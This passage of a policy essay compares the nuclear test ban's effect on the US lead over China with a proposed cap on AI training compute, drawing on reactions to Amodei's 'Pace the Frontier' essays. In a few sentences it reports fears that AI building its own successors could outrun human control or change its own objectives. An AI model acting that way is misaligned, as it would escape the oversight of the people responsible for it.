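Reed also reports that in 1990 China's weapons programme had only one supercomputer that could model an implosion in two dimensions, in the Changsha factory that had built it. Designers travelled there from Beijing, 1,300 kilometres away, until their own institute got a second machine in 1993. They were preparing the advanced designs that China planned to test in 1992, so poor computing did not stop them making competitive warheads while they could still test them. Once the tests stopped, they had to rely much more on computers.

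The value of the remaining American lead depends on whether anyone builds new warhead designs. Kulacki thinks both countries may now be able to develop reliable new warheads without exploding any. If he is right, the American test archive will matter much less than it did. But Hecker, the National Research Council, and Kristensen and colleagues all doubt that China could move far from its tested designs without new explosive tests. The United States has not used its better archive to deploy a new nuclear explosive, so its greater knowledge has so far produced few visible advantages in weapons.

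### The ability to deter

Under Deng, China could not be confident of striking back at the United States. Its only type of intercontinental missile was the DF-5, and according to Zhao, the government spent too little on it to be sure it could reach the American mainland. The missiles ran on liquid fuel and stood at fixed sites, which made them vulnerable to attack.

Kristensen and colleagues now count 475 Chinese launchers for missiles that can reach the mainland United States. They estimate that more than 300 of these may have missiles assigned to them, with over 400 warheads. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in March 2025 that China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States (cited in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*).

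The number of launchers overstates China's strength, because many of the new silos may be empty. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles at its three new silo fields, but Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. American intelligence also reported that some silo lids did not work properly because of corruption. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage and has about 34 deployed, while the United States has roughly 1,770 deployed. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues conclude that no attacker could be sure of preventing Chinese retaliation, because many launchers are hidden in tunnels across large mountain areas.

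The test ban did little to hold back China's nuclear deterrent. To deter an attack, China needed missiles that could survive it and warheads light enough for them to carry, and it had developed those warheads before it stopped testing. A warhead 80 per cent as efficient as the best American one deters nearly as well. In terms of deterrence, China's weapons scientists lost less from the ban than their complaints in 1993 suggested, partly because they got most of the tests they needed before it began.

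### Who would gain from new tests?

Several American experts say that China would gain the most. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* argues that further tests benefit states with small stockpiles and little test data, and names China and North Korea. Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes the same argument from diminishing returns. Acton expects that a return to full-sized tests would "level the playing field" and let China develop new types of weapon. Heather Williams, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that the "asymmetry in test data" has annoyed officials in Beijing, according to The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?*

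The National Interest's *Why China's Alleged Nuclear Testing Makes Case for Ratifying the Test Ban*, which urges the Senate to ratify the CTBT, calls the difference in past tests a considerable American advantage and says that keeping the ban preserves it. Supporters of the treaty now try to persuade Americans with almost the same argument that Chinese scientists raised as a complaint in the 1990s.

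These writers all want to prevent new tests, so they have reason to emphasise what China would gain, and Zhang's findings suggest that they may exaggerate it. If China already has warheads nearly as efficient as the American ones, more testing would improve its ordinary missile warheads only a little. It would probably gain more from testing unfamiliar designs. Weitz mentions warheads for battlefield use and for hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre at very high speed towards a target. He adds that China might want to check that its old warheads still work, or to make them safer.

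Not everyone agrees that the United States has little to gain. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) criticised the treaty at a meeting of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Robinson had run the Sandia weapons laboratory, and Foster had run Livermore. According to their discussion, which Schneider quotes, the three laboratories asked in 1995 for permission to go on testing below one kiloton to check whether a weapon's first stage still worked. The laboratories therefore thought these tests were useful, although their directors then assured President Clinton that they could manage without them.

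Critics such as Schneider worry mainly that China and Russia break the ban while the United States keeps it. That is compatible with the argument that China would gain most from new tests. The ban protects the lead of the United States, which has the most test data, if everyone observes it, but other countries can catch up if only the United States does.

### What would have happened without a ban?

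Comparing 1996 with 2026 shows how the American lead changed, but not how much the ban affected it. That depends on what the two countries would have done without the ban. The United States still had tests to run in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, it had nearly finished preparing a joint test with Britain, called Icecap, when the moratorium stopped it.

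If both countries had gone on testing, China would have learned more from each explosion, but the United States could have carried out many more of them. It could also have developed the advanced weapons it had studied earlier, a kind that simulation has not so far produced. The National Research Council says developing them would have taken several multi-kiloton tests.

However, testing more does not guarantee a growing lead. In the 1950s the United States exploded nearly three bombs for every Soviet one, but the Soviet Union still narrowed the gap, according to War on the Rocks, an American defence journal. A late starter can catch up with fewer tests if the leader is mostly refining what it already knows. The Soviet Union was also making an enormous industrial effort, unlike China in the 1990s.

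Without the ban, it is at least as likely that China would have kept testing alone for a while, because Congress had stopped American tests before the treaty. The United States might then have resumed testing in response.

If each doubling of the number of tests adds the same amount of knowledge, thirty more years of Chinese tests at the old average rate would have closed roughly a fifth of the knowledge gap with the United States, provided the United States did not test. If the United States had also resumed testing at its old average rate, China would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap. So the ban did much to protect the American lead in knowledge only if the United States would otherwise have tested rarely or not at all.

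The United States paid for much of the computing at its weapons laboratories, and for their largest laser, because it had given up nuclear testing. Without a ban, Chinese designers would probably have faced a rival with more test data but less advanced simulation. Computers would have become faster anyway, but the American government would have had less reason to build so many experiments to support simulation.

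China also had to think about its neighbours. Acton expects that a Chinese test today would almost inevitably lead India to test, and that Pakistan would follow. Something similar could have happened if the major powers had never stopped testing. India had exploded only one device before 1998 and would have learned far more than China from each new test, so continued testing could have helped it catch up with China even as China gained on the United States.

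## Does the case apply to limits on AI training?

To build a large AI model, a developer does a training run, a calculation that takes thousands of chips weeks or months. More computing power has usually produced more capable models, so some people who fear advanced AI want a *training cap*, a limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Critics could make the same complaint about a cap that Chinese weapons scientists made about the test ban, that whoever was ahead when it started would stay ahead.

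Chinese commentators have made much the same complaint about American proposals to slow AI down, but none of those quoted below mentions the test ban. The state-run Global Times called one proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), but it was complaining about the containment of China, not nuclear arms control. Any comparison with the test ban therefore has to rest on how the two limits work.

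### What Chinese critics object to

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, adopted the phrase in September, and the Chinese reactions below all came after that.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the rate of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the call.

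None of this amounts to a training cap. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But in the same essay, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

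The Chinese government replied in general terms. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry may have been blunter. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. But *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the ministry made a very similar remark, about an American "monopoly", in response to a different charge, that Chinese companies were copying American models, so it may not have been talking about the essay.

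Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, came closest to claiming that limits would freeze a lead. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang described the proposal as an attempt by the front-runners "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies can afford safety tests and outside audits while newer and smaller ones would struggle, so the rules would slow competitors more than the leaders. That argument doesn't really carry over to the nuclear case, because a state can stop testing without spending much.

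Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", in an interview reported by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. This sounds like the simulation claim, except that Ma expected the leaders to ignore the slowdown, while under the simulation claim the leader obeys the limit and advances anyway.

By the end of November, both companies said they had slowed down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed "at a real competitive cost". Six weeks is a short delay, and the evidence is the companies' own word, but it is more than Ma predicted.

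Almost all of these Chinese remarks come from interviews that the Global Times arranged and published within a week of the essay, so they are better evidence of what Chinese state media wanted to say than of what Chinese AI researchers think. A personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is probably more candid. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026), Liu feared a future in which a few companies keep the most advanced AI and everyone else has only weak AI. Liu wanted the best models to be open and cheap, and particularly did not want Anthropic to be the company in control. The post is about who owns AI and does not discuss a cap, but someone with this fear would presumably oppose a rule that helped one company stay ahead.

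Other Chinese experts object to a slowdown for reasons unrelated to who is ahead. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount." Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, according to Faisal. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought the pace should depend on evidence and the market, and suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and freedom to innovate. Both spoke two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on slowing down. Several American officials have made the same case as Gao and Gong.

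The suspicion of self-interest also exists in the United States. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry obtains for its own protection. Meanwhile, Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China.

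Some critics think a slowdown would protect the American lead, and others think it would give the lead away. Both can be right because they have different limits in mind. Johnson was thinking of a halt that binds only American companies, while Zhang and Ma were thinking of rules that the leaders write for everyone, combined with chip controls.

### The test ban and a training cap side by side

The main parts of the nuclear case all have a counterpart in AI.

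| | Test ban | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden activity | Any nuclear explosion | Any training run above a set amount of computing |
| What the leader keeps | Test archive, proven designs, experienced designers | Algorithms, data, existing models, skilled staff |
| How the leader can go on learning | Simulation, lasers, subcritical experiments | Smaller training runs, research with AI systems, computing for running finished models |
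| American controls on the follower's computers | Supercomputers in the 1990s | Advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment today |

A developer's records of its past training runs are similar to a nuclear test archive. They show how performance changed with model size, data and method, and which promising ideas failed. Engineers use these records to predict what a large run will produce before they pay for it. A competitor that has done fewer runs has to guess more often.

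The leader would also keep most of the value of its computers. According to Global Times, Anthropic has signed contracts for computing worth $35 billion with one supplier and $45 billion with another, and has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years. Under a training cap, developers would still need computers to run finished models for customers and to do research, which the cap would not restrict.

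In research, the simulation claim is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. A developer with more chips can use more of these systems to find better training methods without exceeding a training limit. It can then check a new method by training a model under the limit and seeing how well it works, whereas American weapons designers cannot check a new warhead by detonating it.

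Chip controls complete the parallel with the test ban. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though what it allows has changed several times. In his September essay, Amodei also called for action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent chips they cannot import.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see what a cap does to a lead. Suppose the leading developer can put 100 units of computing into one training run, five times the follower's 20. Suppose also that the leader's methods are more efficient and get three times as much from each unit. Multiplying computing by efficiency gives what engineers call *effective computing*. The leader has 300 and the follower 20, a ratio of 15.

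| Cap on one run | Leader uses | Follower uses | Leader's effective computing | Follower's effective computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The follower cannot reach a cap of 50, so that cap limits only the leader and halves the gap. A cap of 20 or less removes the fivefold difference in computing but leaves the threefold difference in efficiency. On these numbers, any cap low enough to affect the leader narrows the gap in new models. The test ban, by contrast, left the ratio of American to Chinese tests unchanged at 1,030 to 45.

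But the table covers only new models. If the cap is 10 and both developers may keep using their existing models, the leader still has one that took 300 units of effective computing to train, and the follower has one that took 20. Neither can train a better one until its methods improve a great deal, so the old ratio of 15 remains. This is almost exactly the situation the freeze claim describes.

A cap of 100 would have the opposite effect. The leader could no longer advance by using more computing, but the follower could still increase its computing from 20 units to 100, which would reduce the ratio to 3. A high cap is therefore better for the follower than a low one, as long as old models remain in use and the follower can get the chips.

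A cap also stops the follower from making up for poor methods by using more computing, a loss the table does not show. Without a cap, the follower could match a leader who is three times as efficient by doing a training run three times as large. If a cap holds both of them to 10 units, the follower cannot use the 30 it would need to draw level, so it can catch up only by improving its methods. Chinese weapons designers were in a similar position after 1996, when they could no longer use explosions to answer questions that the Americans had already answered.

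The leader also benefits from its spare computing. Under a cap of 10, it can do ten full-sized runs in the time the follower needs for two, then keep the best result and learn from the other nine. If this doubled the leader's efficiency while the follower's stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 3 to 6, still well below 15. But it would keep growing if the leader kept finding improvements faster than the follower.

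Chip controls can also undo part of the levelling. If they cut the follower's computing from 20 units to 5, below the cap of 10, the ratio in new models goes back up from 3 to 6. The follower also has even less computing left for research.

The real numbers are uncertain, and each doubling of effective computing may add only a little to what a model can do. The example also assumes that the leader's methods are three times as efficient at every size, although some improvements help only in large runs.

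### Where the comparison fails

The test ban stopped nuclear tests, which China still needed and the United States had already carried out more than a thousand times. A cap on AI training would instead limit an American advantage, because American companies can train on more and better chips than Chinese companies can. If American companies wanted only to stay ahead of China, it would be odd for them to ask for a cap. Amodei has not asked for one, and the measures that would widen the American lead, according to the essay, are restrictions on China.

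China's position could change, however. Its engineers have already replaced American processors in their fastest supercomputers. If they expect to do the same with AI chips, a permanent cap would take effect just before their investment paid off. In 1986, Deng Jiaxian and his colleagues had a similar fear about a test ban.

A cap also leaves the follower free to practise. Chinese designers have had no new explosions to learn from since July 1996, if China has kept its word. An AI developer under a cap could still do any number of training runs below the limit and test the resulting models as thoroughly as it liked, so its counterpart to a test archive would keep growing. Kulacki argues that a country that has done fewer nuclear tests learns more from each one. If the same is true of training runs, the gap in experience should shrink over time. But the leader can do more runs, so the gap is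 likely to shrink only if the follower has enough chips to keep doing a reasonable number.

AI methods spread much more easily than nuclear test data. Anyone can download open models, and Global Times cites a report that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Developers have built more than 113,000 variants of one Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a model, competitors in the United States and elsewhere can study it.

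A follower can also learn from models that their owners keep closed. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities with much less computing. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC News. No comparable shortcut existed for nuclear weapons, because Chinese physicists could not query an American warhead as a developer can query a model.

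These channels help explain why the lead in AI is small. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index* put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, a figure Qi quotes. This figure may understate the lead, because it probably predates the acceleration Amodei describes and because companies can use stronger models internally than they release. Still, a limit that froze a lead of this size would disadvantage China much less than a ban that froze a 23-to-1 difference in nuclear tests.

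A small lead also makes a slowdown harder for the leader to accept. Lifland (2026), replying to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower work and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Lifland, who works for a research group that forecasts the future of AI, concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. In 1996, by contrast, the United States could stop nuclear testing for decades without much fear that China would overtake it in knowledge.

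The last large difference is that a training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test. Distant seismometers can pick up a full-sized nuclear test, but a training run has no seismic signal. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are working, but neither shows what the chips are calculating. The same data centre can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. In the 1990s, American officials had the same trouble telling what exported supercomputers were being used for.

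Poor detection makes it harder to tell which side a cap would protect. If everyone obeys, the leader keeps its better methods. A follower that secretly exceeds the limit can catch up, and if the leader does so, the gap widens without the follower knowing. So each side has reason to suspect the other. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, while Ma expects American companies not to slow down.

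Amodei proposes that American companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that someone independent can check the companies' promises. The essay's example is METR, an American organisation. Chinese developers might not accept its word alone, and could reasonably ask that every country have the same means of checking, as Du Shuhua wanted under a test ban.

### Which limits would answer the complaint?

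Whether a cap on AI training would freeze a lead depends mostly on its level and its treatment of existing models. A cap near the size of the leader's largest past training run would address China's complaint fairly well, because the follower could still grow towards it. But people who fear advanced AI would find this a weak limit, since it lets every developer reach the size that already worries them. A much lower cap would do more for safety, but it would freeze the lead unless it also restricted models trained before it took effect, and their developers would be very reluctant to withdraw their best products.

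A cap that covers only training would also leave the leader free to advance through research. Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests American legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. According to Faisal, the essay proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days after new advances. If such a rule bound both countries, it would restrict the activity most likely to turn an advantage in chips into an advantage in methods. An American law would bind only developers in the United States, which would help the follower.

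Chip controls are the hardest part to reconcile with a training cap that China could regard as fair. In the 1990s the test ban and the controls reinforced each other, because a state that could not test needed more computing. Under a low training cap, by contrast, developers would need fewer chips for training because their runs would be small. The United States could then, in principle, let China buy enough chips to train up to the cap and run the resulting models. But it would have reasons to refuse, because China could also use the chips for a secret run above the limit or for military work.

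Amodei rejects such a trade for now. The second essay calls on the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls this contradictory, according to People's Daily Online. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" asked Lizzi Lee of the US-based Asia Society in an Associated Press interview published by ABC News.

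Amodei's position is coherent. In the September essay, he argues that democratic countries need the American lead for their security, and that pacing would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But this means a Chinese reader can find the motive stated in the essay, whereas Sha Zukang had to guess at the motive behind the test ban. A training cap that came with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would confirm the complaint that such limits freeze an American lead. China would have fewer chips than the cap allowed and less chance to learn from stronger models, and it would be no closer to American methods.

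Lifland would instead have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that both countries accepted. It would be hard to call this offer a trick to hold China back, because the leader would stop first, as Liu Gongliang asked the Americans to do with nuclear testing in 1993. But if China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing, while it tried to slow China down. Officials in Beijing would know about this fallback too, so they might still distrust the offer.

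The test quotas that Chinese experts suggested in Beijing in 1993 would suit AI better than they suited nuclear weapons. Governments could limit each country to the same small number of large training runs a year. This would stop the leader from using its extra chips to do more large runs, and the follower would probably learn more from each run. The two countries would still have to agree on how large a run may be and who counts the runs.
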